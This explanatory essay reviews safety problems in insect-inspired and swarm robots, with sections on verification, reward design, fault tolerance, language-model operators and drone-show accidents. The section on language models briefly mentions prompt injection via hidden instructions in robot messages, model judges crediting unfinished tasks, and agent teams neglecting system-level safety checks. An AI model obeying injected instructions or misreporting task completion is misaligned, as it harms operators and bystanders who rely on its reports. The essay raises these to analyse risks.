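Artificial evolution repeatedly copies and alters the highest-scoring controllers in a population. Because it needs only a score, it suits spiking networks, which are awkward to train with standard methods because they signal in all-or-nothing pulses. In 2020, researchers in Delft evolved small spiking networks in a simplified simulation to land using visual flow, and the networks then landed a physical drone. *Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor* (2020) extended this work to a chip designed for spiking networks.

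An evolved controller can be tiny, but nobody designed its parts to be understandable. Like a trained controller, it can also exploit a flawed scoring rule. The same kind of search produced the accidental radio and the six-legged walker that ran on its back.

### Does copying an animal make a robot safe?

The case for these controllers is strongest where a robot has to react quickly with few parts. A reflex that links a sensor directly to a motor needs no map and can keep working when a more complicated program fails. Insect-inspired networks are small enough to run on cheap processors. Simulations suggest that some tolerate a changed actuator or a lost sensor, which matters at insect scale because there is little room for backups.

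Natural selection favoured behaviour that helped insects survive and reproduce. Flies take off readily because an unnecessary take-off uses only a little energy, while ignoring a predator can be fatal. In Muñoz Arias's simulation of a male fly, the network signalled take-off in 20 of 20 runs when a dark disc expanded in front of the fly, and in 18 of 20 runs when the fly merely stood inside a turning striped drum. The same reflex could make a robot jump away from a hand reaching to switch it off, perhaps into somebody's face.

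A reflex that works in an animal's natural habitat can also fail elsewhere. Many insects keep level by turning their backs towards the brightest light, which works under an open sky but can keep them circling a lamp. A robot with that reflex would need testing near lamps, even if it worked reliably in a meadow. A species can also prosper while most of its members die young, but few operators would accept similar losses among their robots.

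A controller copied from an animal may not behave like the animal. The female fly's network never signalled take-off in response to the expanding disc, possibly because its map of the visual system is incomplete. A robot built from that map would have lacked the escape reflex. Copying an insect is a good way to find a compact design, but the safety case has to come from tests and proofs on the robot itself.

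### Steering living insects

Some researchers fit electronics to living insects instead of building robots. A small backpack sends electrical pulses to the insect's muscles, nerves or sense organs, and the insect keeps its own balance. Burns (2026), in *The world's 9 weirdest real-life cyborg insects*, describes giant flower beetles with six electrodes in their flight muscles and the parts of the brain that process vision. Pulses to the muscles on one side can make a beetle turn. Steering fails when an electrode shifts, or when the insect gets used to the pulses or does something else. Researchers have also implanted electrodes in hawkmoth pupae so that the flight muscles grow around them, which Burns says is more reliable than operating on adults. When the electronics are switched off, the insect regains control and can keep moving.

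Scientists disagree about whether insects feel pain, so the animals' welfare is a concern. The European Union's law on animal experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not insects. Implanting electrodes in a pupa may spare the adult moth an operation, but leaves them in its muscles for life. Pulses to the visual system raise a further concern because they may change what the animal experiences as well as how it moves.

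### What can be proved

Formal verification tries to prove that a controller stays within stated limits for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Take a toy controller with two neurons. Its input is the robot's tilt x, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2 radians (about 11° either way), and its neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, −2x).

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.4. The motor command is h₂ − h₁, so by interval arithmetic it lies between −0.4 and 0.4. This bound is exact because the command equals −2x.

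Now suppose the power drawn is proportional to h₁ + h₂ and the battery can supply at most 0.5. The true maximum of the sum is 0.4, because each neuron is zero whenever the other is positive. Interval arithmetic ignores this and adds the two separate maxima, giving a bound of 0.8, which is over the limit. Interval bounds can raise false alarms like this one, but an unsafe controller never passes the check.

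Splitting the range of tilts at zero removes the false alarm. For tilts from 0 to 0.2, h₂ is zero and the sum is at most 0.4. For negative tilts, h₁ is zero and the same limit holds. Each such neuron can double the number of cases. If the flight controller with eight neurons per layer used them, its two layers would give at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases, which a computer could check one by one. The usual version, with 128 per layer, would give up to 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Verification programs rule out most cases in large groups, but small networks are still much easier to verify.

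Spiking networks are harder to verify because each neuron's voltage depends on what happened earlier. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) converted five ordinary controllers for pendulums and a car's cruise control into spiking ones. Three of the five could produce commands outside the original controller's safe range, even though they matched its output closely on average. For a pendulum controller with 50 hidden neurons, the analysis took 0.2 seconds when the network ran for four time steps per command and 2.8 hours when it ran for twenty.

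Random firing makes the problem worse. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, counted the states that a checker must consider for neurons connected in a chain:

| Neurons in the chain | Full model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 246 | 11 |
| 3 | 13,180 | 28 |
| 4 | 362,289 | 88 |

The simplified model rounds the strength of each connection to one of a few whole numbers, which can change the result near a neuron's firing threshold. For example, an input of 80 should just fire a neuron with a threshold of 80, but on the coarse scale the input rounds to 2 and the threshold to 3, so the neuron stays silent. The butterfly robot's networks have 430 spiking neurons in total. The neurons don't fire at random, which helps, but the networks are still far larger than anything in the table.

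A controller that learns during flight poses a different problem, because a proof about its current connections does not cover those it learns later. The honeybee-inspired drone trains a new network for each home, so each network would need its own proof. Engineers could instead verify limits on the commands that any such network may send.

Even a perfect proof about the commands doesn't show that the robot stays upright. That also depends on how the body responds. Suppose the toy robot's tilt one step later is

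x′ = x + bu + w,

where u = −2x is the command, b is the strength of the wings and w is the push from a gust. With b = 0.8 and no wind, x′ = −0.6x, so the tilt shrinks at every step. With gusts of up to 0.08 radians per step, it is at most 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.2, and the robot provably stays in its original range. But if the wings are 33 per cent stronger than the model assumes, b is about 1.06 and x′ is about −1.13x. The robot then overcorrects more at each step until it falls over, although the controller is exactly the one in the proof. (The 0.75 g aerobatic robot survived a deliberate error of that size, so its controller evidently left more margin.)

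The loop also magnifies false alarms. If the checker treats the tilt x and the command u as unrelated, it bounds the next tilt by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 radians, when the true maximum without wind is 0.12. After five steps its bound is about 24 radians, or nearly four turns, even though the robot is almost level. Useful methods must track how the command depends on the tilt.

Current test problems are still modest. The quadrotor in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) has a controller with two layers of 32 neurons and a linear equation of motion with six variables. The controller commands tilt angles directly, so the model leaves out how the vehicle reaches them, which is the hard part for an insect-scale flyer. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a quadrotor model that also covers rotation, with twelve variables and a controller with three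 layers of 64 neurons.

For flapping robots, the equations are a bigger obstacle to a proof than the size of the network. El Filali and colleagues say that flexible wings and variations in manufacturing make a reliable simple model particularly difficult to build. A proof would have to allow for a range of wing strengths and gusts, which engineers would have to measure on real robots.

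## How group behaviour arises in a swarm and goes wrong

Robots in a swarm react to one another, so the outcome depends on how their reactions combine as well as on each robot's controller. Even a robot that provably stays level can get stuck in a traffic jam. The evidence in this section comes from simulations and from wheeled robots, mostly about 7 cm across. Crowding and lost contact should affect smaller robots similarly, but wheeled robots can't reproduce what happens when a flying robot in a crowd falls.

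### Three rules and three robots

Many swarm designs start from three rules:

1. Keep apart: move away from any neighbour closer than a set distance.
2. Align: turn towards the average heading of the neighbours.
3. Stay together: move towards neighbours that are too far away.

Three robots, A, B and C, illustrate the second rule. They fly in a row with headings of 0°, 30° and 90°. Each can sense only the robots next to it, so A and C can't sense each other. At every step, each robot turns halfway towards the average heading of its neighbours.

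| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 30° | 90° |
| 1 | 15° | 37.5° | 60° |
| 2 | 26.3° | 37.5° | 48.8° |
| 3 | 31.9° | 37.5° | 43.1° |

The difference between A and C halves at each step, and all three robots approach 37.5°. This is a very small example of emergent behaviour, because no robot started with that heading and no program contains it. The other two rules keep the spacing steady, so someone on the ground might think the robots were following a leader.

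If the only change is that each robot turns all the way to its neighbours' average instead of halfway, the headings become 30°, 45° and 30°, then 45°, 30° and 45°, and keep alternating. If the robots turn halfway but calculate each turn from headings measured one step earlier, B swings between 30° and 45° indefinitely. A busy radio channel could therefore make a stable swarm oscillate by delaying readings, even if the rules stay the same.

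A shorter sensing range splits the group. If B and C lose contact at the start, A and B settle on 15° while C continues at 90°. At 1 m/s, the distance between C and the other two grows by about 1.2 m every second. The third rule can't bring them back together because it applies only to neighbours a robot can sense. Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues, in *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*, expect a drone swarm to get steadily worse as its communication range shrinks, then fall apart at some critical point. This is an example, not a measurement, but their advice to look for such tipping points before deployment seems sound.

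The keep-apart distance can cause congestion. Suppose the robots keep the same distance from hedges as from each other, and they come to a gap in a hedge 2 m wide. If the distance is 0.9 m, they can pass through the middle in single file. If it is 1.1 m, every point in the gap is too close to at least one side, so no robot enters, and the stay-together rule keeps the whole group in front of the hedge.

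### Swarms that either work or jam

Adding robots can have the same effect as changing a rule. In *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) simulated three systems with increasing numbers of robots in a fixed space. The first was a warehouse where robots hang from rails and carry bags. The number of robots reaching their destinations rose in line with the number entering, up to about 10,000 an hour. Around that rate, some runs still worked at full speed while others collapsed almost completely.

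The other two systems were much smaller. Robots that nudged pucks towards a goal did best in groups of about six, and with ten or more the runs divided roughly into successes and failures. A swarm moving towards a light was fastest with about 15 robots, but some runs began to stall at that size.

Average performance doesn't show this split. A swarm that delivers half its maximum on average may be reaching that maximum in half its runs and delivering almost nothing in the rest. An engineer who adds robots until the average peaks may stop at the number where jams begin. Kuckling and colleagues also warn that a swarm near this point can run well for a long time before it breaks down, so a short test could miss the problem.

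One mathematical model sorts robots into those working alone, those sharing space and those getting in the way. For some settings and swarm sizes, it has two stable states, one mostly flowing and one mostly jammed. Removing a few robots might then fail to clear a jam, even if a swarm that started at the smaller size would not have jammed.

*Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) distinguishes congestion of movement, where robots block one another's way, from congestion of communication, where conflicting and outdated beliefs spread through the group. Smaller robots take up less room, which should ease congestion of movement. Their size does not help with congestion of communication, and their small processors and radios may make it worse.

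### Is emergence in the swarm or in the observer?

Researchers disagree about whether emergence is a property of the robots or depends on the observer. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) imagine an observer who sees six objects moving steadily in a circle. These could be parts of one rotating object, such as a merry-go-round, separate objects on preset paths, robots that react to one another, or robots programmed to hold a circle around a target.

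In the third case, each robot's sensor detects only whether another robot is in front of it. The robot turns one way if it detects another robot and the other way if it doesn't. With suitable settings, the robots end up circling, although the rule does not specify a circle.

Vega and Nowzari write the distinction as equations. Let pᵢ be the state of robot i (its position, for example), ṗᵢ the rate at which that state changes, uᵢ its action and P the states of all the robots. If

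ṗᵢ = fᵢ(pᵢ, uᵢ, t),

each robot moves independently, and they call any group pattern nominal emergence. If

ṗᵢ = fᵢ(P, uᵢ, t),

the robots affect one another, and they call the pattern weak emergence. The observer can't tell the two apart from the tracks alone. They conclude that emergence depends on what the observer knows.

There are two opposing views of what makes a pattern emergent. On one view, a pattern is emergent if it is conceptually new compared with the parts, regardless of what anyone knows about it, and surprise alone doesn't make it emergent. On the other, emergence depends on how finely and how widely someone observes the system, but not on their background knowledge.

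Vega and Nowzari's own equations seem to support their opponents. Whether a robot's motion depends on its neighbours is a fact about the robot, and an observer can be wrong about it. But the observer does choose which patterns to name. For instance, the six objects are both circling and evenly spaced, and a person might notice only one of these patterns.

A record of positions may not show an accident investigator why a group of robots moved as it did. The investigator would also need the software, or an experiment such as stopping one robot to see whether the others change course. They will if they are reacting to one another, but not if they are following preset paths.

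The dispute also affects what counts as a fault. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers normally treat an emergent property as a bug to fix, whereas swarm designers want one. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial swarm in use at the time, so nearly all experience of unwanted emergence comes from research.

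### Good scores for robots that block one another

Every robot in a traffic jam may be following its rules correctly and even receiving a high reward. The standard test task is foraging, in which robots search for objects and carry them to a base. They meet most often near the base, and each meeting delays them.

Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, examined a reward that each robot can calculate with its own clock. A robot scores better when it spends a smaller share of its time avoiding collisions. That share is C/(C + P), where C is the time spent on avoidance and P is the productive time that follows. But robots often learned to lower their own share in ways that hindered other robots, and the swarm did worse.

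An invented example shows how. Five robots use one base, and one of them arrives at a crowded entrance. Over the next 30 seconds, it can wait its turn, which costs it 3 seconds, or push in, which costs it 1 second but delays each of the other four by 5 seconds. A simple self-interested reward is P − C. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, compare that reward with an aligned one, which is meant to rise only when the swarm benefits:

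Δ = βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)C̄.

Here n is the number of robots, C̄ is an estimate of the time each other robot loses, α is the penalty for a second of avoidance, and β is the value of a second of work. In the example, α and β are both 1.

| | Wait | Push in |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own productive time, P | 27 s | 29 s |
| Robot's own avoidance time, C | 3 s | 1 s |
| Time lost by each other robot, C̄ | 0 s | 5 s |
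| Self-interested reward | 24 | 28 |
| Aligned reward | 24 | −12 |
| Productive time of all five robots | 147 s | 129 s |

The self-interested reward favours pushing in, even though the group then loses 18 seconds of work. The aligned reward favours waiting, because it deducts two points from the robot for each second another robot loses. Each lost second counts twice, as work not done and as time spent on avoidance.

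Designers could instead give every robot the group's total score, which would remove the conflict of interest but make it hard to work out what each robot had contributed. If nine robots pollinate ten flowers each while a tenth hovers nearby, all ten receive a reward of 90. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) addresses it by dividing the global reward into individual rewards based on what each robot did.

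The aligned reward comes from a related idea, the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(all robots) − G(all robots except i),

where G is the group's score. The idle robot gets 90 − 90 = 0, and each worker gets 90 − 80 = 10. The catch is that no robot can observe what would have happened without it. Kaminka and Douchan therefore estimate the difference from collision times, which brings back some of the error that the formula was meant to remove.

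Shtossel and Kaminka tested both rewards on simulated robots 6.5 cm across, in groups of 4 to 36. The robots spent twelve simulated hours learning to avoid one another. One learning method did much worse with the self-interested reward. Another, which handled each of the robot's eight sensor directions separately, did about as well with either reward, and the researchers can't yet explain why. So a self-interested reward doesn't always lead to blocking, and nobody can yet predict when it will.

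The second method also suits small robots because it stores fewer states. With one yes-or-no reading in each of eight directions, it stores 16 states, while the full method stores 2⁸ = 256. If each reading also included the neighbour's heading, the second method would store 72 states and the full method about 43 million. However, the second method wasn't clearly better than a hand-written avoidance rule. In the arena with a central base, groups of up to twelve robots did about equally well with every method, including random choices, so a trial with few robots can make almost any coordination rule look adequate.

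### Making the robots differ on purpose

Identical robots tend to make the same mistake at the same time. For example, two robots that meet at a doorway will both wait if they always give way, and collide if they never do. In Kaminka and Douchan's experiments with simulated and physical robots, the swarm generally did best when its members learned to respond differently to the same situation.

The three robots that oscillated for ever show why this can help. Suppose B still turns all the way to its neighbours' average, but A and C turn only halfway. The swings then die out and all three settle on 40°. (Making all three turn halfway also works, so variety is only one possible cure.)

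*Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes designing such differences deliberately, using five traits from research on animals: boldness, exploration, activity, aggressiveness and sociability. Each trait is a number τ between 0 and 1 that adjusts the robot's controller. A highly aggressive robot claims right of way, for example, while a less aggressive one does more to avoid others. The designer chooses how the values are spread across the swarm, perhaps with many cautious robots and a few bold, expendable ones.

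A trait can also change with circumstances according to

τ = τ₀ + β(c − c̄),

where τ₀ is the normal value, c is a reading such as battery charge, c̄ is its expected value and β now sets how strongly the robot responds. With τ₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, a robot whose battery is at 40 per cent when the designer expected 80 lowers its activity to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.3. Hunt warns that a strong response to an unreliable or rapidly changing reading can overshoot and make matters worse.

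Hunt points out that no two robots are identical, because their batteries, motors and sensors vary. Designers will get this variety even if they don't plan for it, especially at insect scale.

Hunt argues that a setting such as "boldness = 0.2" is easier for an operator to understand than a neural network. That is plausible for one robot, but it is less clear that an operator could predict how a thousand robots would behave after changing the setting on a hundred of them. Variety among the robots also makes testing harder, because a mixture that works in one proportion may jam in another.

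### The robot that holds the others back

The best physical evidence on faults within a swarm comes from robots that move towards an infrared beacon. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield used ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled research robots. The robots had rules for keeping apart and staying together, but none for aligning their headings. Each robot could detect whether the beacon was shining on it but not where the beacon was.

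Robots at the front of the group block the beacon's light from those behind. Lit robots keep a slightly larger distance from their neighbours, so when a shaded robot comes up behind a lit one, the lit robot turns away first, which tends to take it towards the beacon. A robot that hasn't avoided anything for 2.5 seconds turns back towards the centre of the group. Together these rules move the swarm to the beacon, although one robot alone can't find it. The experiments needed at least five working robots.

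An earlier paper, *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005), analysed how six possible faults would affect five group behaviours in a similar swarm that used radio. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. A robot that lost all power was the least harmful because it became an ordinary obstacle. A robot whose motors failed while its radio still worked was the most harmful because the others continued to treat it as a member of the group. The paper described this robot as anchoring the swarm.

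Bjerknes and Winfield then measured how long the e-puck swarm took to leave failed robots behind, averaging ten runs for each condition:

| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| No slowing effect (calculated baseline) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors and working signals | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors and working signals | 1,279 s, but 4 of 10 runs failed |

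Times varied a lot between runs, so the 59-second difference between the baseline and the runs with one dead robot could be due to chance. The much longer delay with working signals is too large to dismiss as chance. Sometimes a healthy robot stayed behind, circling the broken one.

The broken robot correctly signals its presence, unlike a Byzantine robot, which sends false messages. The harm comes from the rule that makes the robots stay together. The same fault could occur in flying robots if one with a broken wing lay on the ground and kept transmitting while its neighbours hovered above it.

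Winfield and Nembrini suggest giving swarms something like an immune system, in which robots identify a partly failed neighbour and isolate it. Bjerknes and Winfield expect such faults to be hard for neighbours to detect. A simpler option might be for each robot to turn off its own signal if it commands its motors for several seconds but measures no movement. This would take very little computing and make the worst fault almost as harmless as the mildest one, but it is untested and would fail if the motion sensor were also broken.

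### Why a bigger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield treat a swarm as a system that works as long as at least k of its n robots work. If each robot has a probability p of still working, the reliability of the swarm is

R = Σ (from i = k to n) [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

Each term is the probability that exactly i robots are working. If robots fail at a constant average rate, the probability that any one robot is still working after time t is p = e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time before a robot fails. The researchers had no value of M for e-pucks, so they used 8 hours, from a study of 13 other robots.

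Suppose a swarm of ten robots needs at least five working (k = 5). After 100 minutes, each robot has an 81 per cent chance of still working, and the swarm has a 99.5 per cent chance of having at least five working robots. After four hours, these chances fall to 61 and 84 per cent. Adding robots would make the swarm more reliable if k stayed at five.

The anchoring effect changes this. The swarm always escaped one robot with dead motors, but two such robots out of ten sometimes stopped it completely, so Bjerknes and Winfield assume that 90 per cent of the robots must work. They also estimate how long a swarm of n robots takes to get clear of a broken member. The swarm's speed is proportional to 1/√n and its width to √n, so the time it takes to move half its own width is proportional to n. If the ten-robot trials are typical, that time is 87.9 seconds per robot.

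The swarm stays reliable only if no more than a tenth of its robots fail during that time. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Failures to expect in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 1 | 0.3 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 2 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4 | 4.6 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 min | 8 | 17.3 | 0.5% |

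Doubling the size of a swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate but nearly quadruples the expected number, because there are twice as many robots and each must run for twice as long. When Bjerknes and Winfield raised the robots' mean time before failure from 8 to 24 hours, the largest swarm with 90 per cent reliability grew from about 20 robots to 70.

Only the ten-robot results come from experiments. The model also overestimates risk by counting every failure as the worst kind. Because it treats failures as independent, it underestimates the risk from a wrong file or a jammed radio band that affects all the robots. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the argument behind them holds for any swarm in which failures accumulate faster than the group can escape them.

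A failed robot disrupts some swarms more than others. If each robot in an orchard pollinates flowers on its own, a failure loses only that robot's work, unless the broken robot gets in the others' way. Robots that must cooperate to move or stay in contact are more vulnerable. Insect-scale flyers have the added problem that their parts may last minutes instead of hours, although a fast-flying swarm might leave a broken member behind much sooner.

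A swarm tolerates many complete failures without extra engineering, but the beacon experiments, which Winfield helped to run, show that partial failures need deliberate countermeasures. These results fit badly with the claim he and his colleagues made that a swarm's robustness "comes for free".

### Language models as designers and operators

Designers have to work backwards from the group behaviour they want to the rules for one robot. *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2026) discusses handing part of this job to language models and vision-language models. This viewpoint article reports no experiments of its own.

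They describe two roles for a model, designer and operator. A designer turns a description or sketch of the desired group behaviour into code for the individual robots. An operator runs during the mission, takes in a robot's sensor readings and messages, and chooses what the robot does next. In their example, a robot photographs a loose bolt, and the operator model calls a function for handling it that doesn't exist yet. A designer model then writes the function and sends it to the rest of the swarm, and the robots deal with the bolt.

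This could save engineers a lot of time and let people without programming skills direct a swarm. A rescue swarm could respond to a building collapse that nobody had planned for. If the robots exchanged messages in ordinary language, people could also read them afterwards, which is harder with the signals most swarms use.

The swarm's behaviour becomes harder to predict. Strobel and colleagues note that these models usually have no training in how individual rules combine into group behaviour, so code that looks sensible for one robot may produce the wrong pattern in the group. Engineers can simulate the swarm and revise the code before deployment, but nobody inspects code written during a mission. In the bolt example, any mistake in the new function would reach every robot that received it.

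Operator models add randomness because they can respond differently to the same situation. If a swarm splits, its parts build up different message histories and may act inconsistently when they meet again. More neighbours also mean longer inputs and slower replies, which could add the kind of delay that made the three robots oscillate. A hostile user or a compromised robot might reprogram other robots by hiding instructions in a message.

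Strobel and colleagues suggest restricting models to an approved list of commands, blocking their access to critical parts such as the communication system, and having robots vote on their next action. They also propose a compromise in which people check a controller template in advance and the model changes only a few of its settings. This seems the most promising option for safety, because engineers can test a limited range of settings. They would still need to test combinations of settings across the whole swarm, since one small change made A, B and C oscillate.

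They also suggest that a vision-language model could watch videos of the swarm and report unwanted behaviour. It could make the same errors as the model judges that gave robot arms credit for unfinished tasks, and it would have many more robots to follow. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in software alone, where language-model agents working in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system than a single agent doing the same job.

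Insect-scale robots can't run these models onboard. Even a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about a gigabyte at one byte per parameter, or more than 5,000 times the Crazyflie's working memory. The designer role is more realistic, because a large model could run on an ordinary computer and write a tiny controller before the flight. An offboard operator model could also send occasional instructions by radio, but the swarm would then depend on the radio link and the computer running the model.

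## Faults and attacks that reach many robots at once

In a common-cause failure, one shared fault stops a whole group of robots. This undermines the main argument for using many cheap robots, that the group can keep working after losing a few. The accidents in this section involved show drones of about 0.7 to 1 kg, and the security flaws were in household and walking robots that weigh several kilograms or more. A wrong file or a shared password can affect a whole group whatever the robots weigh, so much of this evidence also applies to insect-scale robots, though the evidence about injuries mostly does not.

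### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose a show uses 500 drones, and each has a probability of 0.001 of failing during the show, whatever happens to the others. The chance of ten or more failures is

P = 1 − Σ (from i = 0 to 9) [500! / (i!(500 − i)!)] × 0.001ⁱ × 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 2 in 10 billion. An operator who flew one show every night would wait about 17 million years, on average, for such a failure.

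Now suppose the drones never fail individually, but they all depend on one file. The file is wrong in one show out of 1,000, and then all 500 drones fail. This makes a mass failure about six million times more likely than when drones fail individually. An operator who runs a show every night would see a mass failure in less than three years, on average.

Both operators lose half a drone per show on average, so you can't tell from the average which problem an operator has. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare fault is absent. If a fault occurs in 1 in 1,000 shows, an operator has a 37 per cent chance of flying 1,000 shows without seeing it.

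Buying better drones reduces only the risk of independent failures. If each drone became ten times more reliable, the chance of ten independent failures would fall by a factor of nearly seven billion, but the chance of a wrong file would still be 1 in 1,000.

Real fleets have both independent and shared faults. Reliability engineers often model the mix with a beta factor, β, the fraction of each machine's failure probability that comes from shared causes. If β is only 1 per cent, the chance of a shared-cause failure is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per show, which is about 60,000 times the chance of ten independent failures.

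An accident in Durham, England, in March 2025 shows what an individual fault looks like. Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2025), describe one drone out of 540, the same model that flew at Orlando. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, corrupted its estimates of position and height. The software calculated that the drone was sinking, so it added thrust, and the drone climbed to 196 m. That was outside its geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a response when a drone crosses it, and the motors cut out. The drone landed in a hedge, 50 m beyond the edge of a safety zone that was itself 60 m wide. (Wear isn't always an individual fault. If a company buys 540 drones together and flies them in the same shows, their motors will age together.)

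### The Orlando accident

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements, a drone-show company, set out 500 drones on a small peninsula in Lake Eola, in Orlando, Florida. The night was clear, with a light wind of 6 knots. The NTSB's preliminary report and the final findings, which a local news station covered in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), give the following events:

1. The pilot entered a show centre about 5 m from the right place, and a heading about 7° off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.
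2. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, and all 500 were on the network about five minutes before the show.
3. The crew restarted the software on the entire fleet. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed. (It is unclear whether these were the two that had missed the update.)
4. At about 18:30 the drones took off. They should have risen in even layers, but the layers were ragged and some drones crossed paths.
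5. The drones lit up and moved towards their first picture, changing position and height as they went. Some collided and fell. One flew at the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest.

The boy needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

The NTSB's probable cause is the pilot's failure to position the show centre over the real launch site. According to WDBO's report of the final findings, the misplaced centre led the software to assign drones to incorrect flight paths. This should replace the preliminary report's explanation that nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. News coverage at the time repeated the earlier explanation, as in FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*.

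A hypothetical row of six drones shows how a misplaced centre could cause collisions. The drones stand at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m, and the plan has a starting point above each one. The pilot enters a centre 2 m too far to the right, which moves the starting points to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 m. Suppose the software first matches every drone that has a starting point directly above it. The four drones from 2 to 5 m look normal, but the drones at 0 and 1 m get the remaining points, at 6 and 7 m, and have to fly through the other four. Sky Elements' software may assign paths differently, but a rule like this would explain why a 5 m shift caused collisions instead of moving the whole show 5 m sideways.

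If so, a simple check before take-off might have caught the error. Each drone has its current position, so the software can measure the distance from there to the start of its path. The check would have to use the largest distance in the group, because in the row of six the median is zero and the largest is 6 m. Nobody has tested this suggestion on the Orlando data.

The heading error was 7°, which moves a point 150 m from the centre of rotation by about 18 m. The NTSB found that the show had moved 18 m closer to the spectators. The geofence was meant to guard against errors in the flight plan, but it rotated with the plan, so a drone could fly much too near the audience while its software correctly calculated that it was inside the boundary.

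The geofence also had the wrong buffer. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 m to 1 m, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting, which let drones stray farther. No one caught these errors because the company had no formal process for a second person to verify the settings.

The pilot let the remaining drones finish because pausing the show and recovering them in mid-air took several steps. Sky Elements has since added set-up time, more training and a check by a chief pilot or second-in-command. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show.

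### Wind in Melbourne, radio in Sydney

Robots in a fleet are also exposed to the same weather. In July 2023, 427 of 500 drones fell into Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the event almost second by second in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*.

The drones could safely fly in winds of up to 15.6 knots (8 m/s). Before launch, the crew measured winds of up to 14 knots at ground level. Shortly after take-off the wind exceeded the drones' limit, and over the show area it was more than twice that. The ground computer displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot didn't know it did, and the software gave no alert.

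Each 725 g drone followed its own timed path and had no sensors for avoiding the others. They passed within about 1.5 m of one another, and the first position warning came when a drone was more than 0.8 m off target. If 1.5 m is the distance between centres, two drones that each drifted 0.6 m towards the other would have their centres 0.3 m apart. The drones were 0.36 m wide, so they could collide before either one triggered a warning. Gusts push drones unevenly and change the gaps between them, whereas a steady wind might have preserved the gaps by pushing all the drones the same way.

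Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 showed errors. Another 78 showed errors over the next half-minute, and then the fleet moved out over the water on schedule. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because he had not selected any drones to receive it, but his second, five seconds later, worked. Within about a minute, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones. The collapse took just over two and a half minutes from the launch command.

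The emergency procedures suited drones that fail one at a time. The pilot was supposed to treat position warnings as information and intervene only if a drone kept drifting. He had never seen more than one autopilot failure at once, and now there were as many as ten. A fallback that is safe for one robot may also be unsafe when 500 robots use it together. A single drone in trouble could fly back to the launch site, but the ATSB notes that sending the whole fleet back would probably have caused many collisions.

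Divers recovered 236 of the drones. The other 191 stayed in the harbour with about 57 kg of lithium batteries.

The Sydney failure involved a larger fleet but fewer losses. On 25 May 2026, drones at the Vivid Sydney festival began to leave their formation over Cockle Bay. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, put the fleet at about a thousand. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) reports that 89 drones were lost when they hit the water or the ground, and that nobody was hurt. The organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

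The operator, Skymagic, blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment occurring after take-off" (quoted in DroneXL, 2026). It said the change made the drones' positions less accurate, which triggered their automatic emergency procedures, and that the interference was not deliberate. Clarke's *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* describes a change in the frequency that the aircraft used, which would be a different fault. The explanation still rests mainly on Skymagic's account. The ATSB has classified the accident as partly a data-link problem and planned to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

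The Melbourne report suggests how radio trouble could have this effect. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which is too inaccurate for drones flying 1.5 m apart. A stationary receiver near the launch site therefore measures the error and sends corrections by radio, reducing the error to centimetres. If Skymagic's drones use the same method, losing the corrections would make their positions uncertain by more than the gaps between them.

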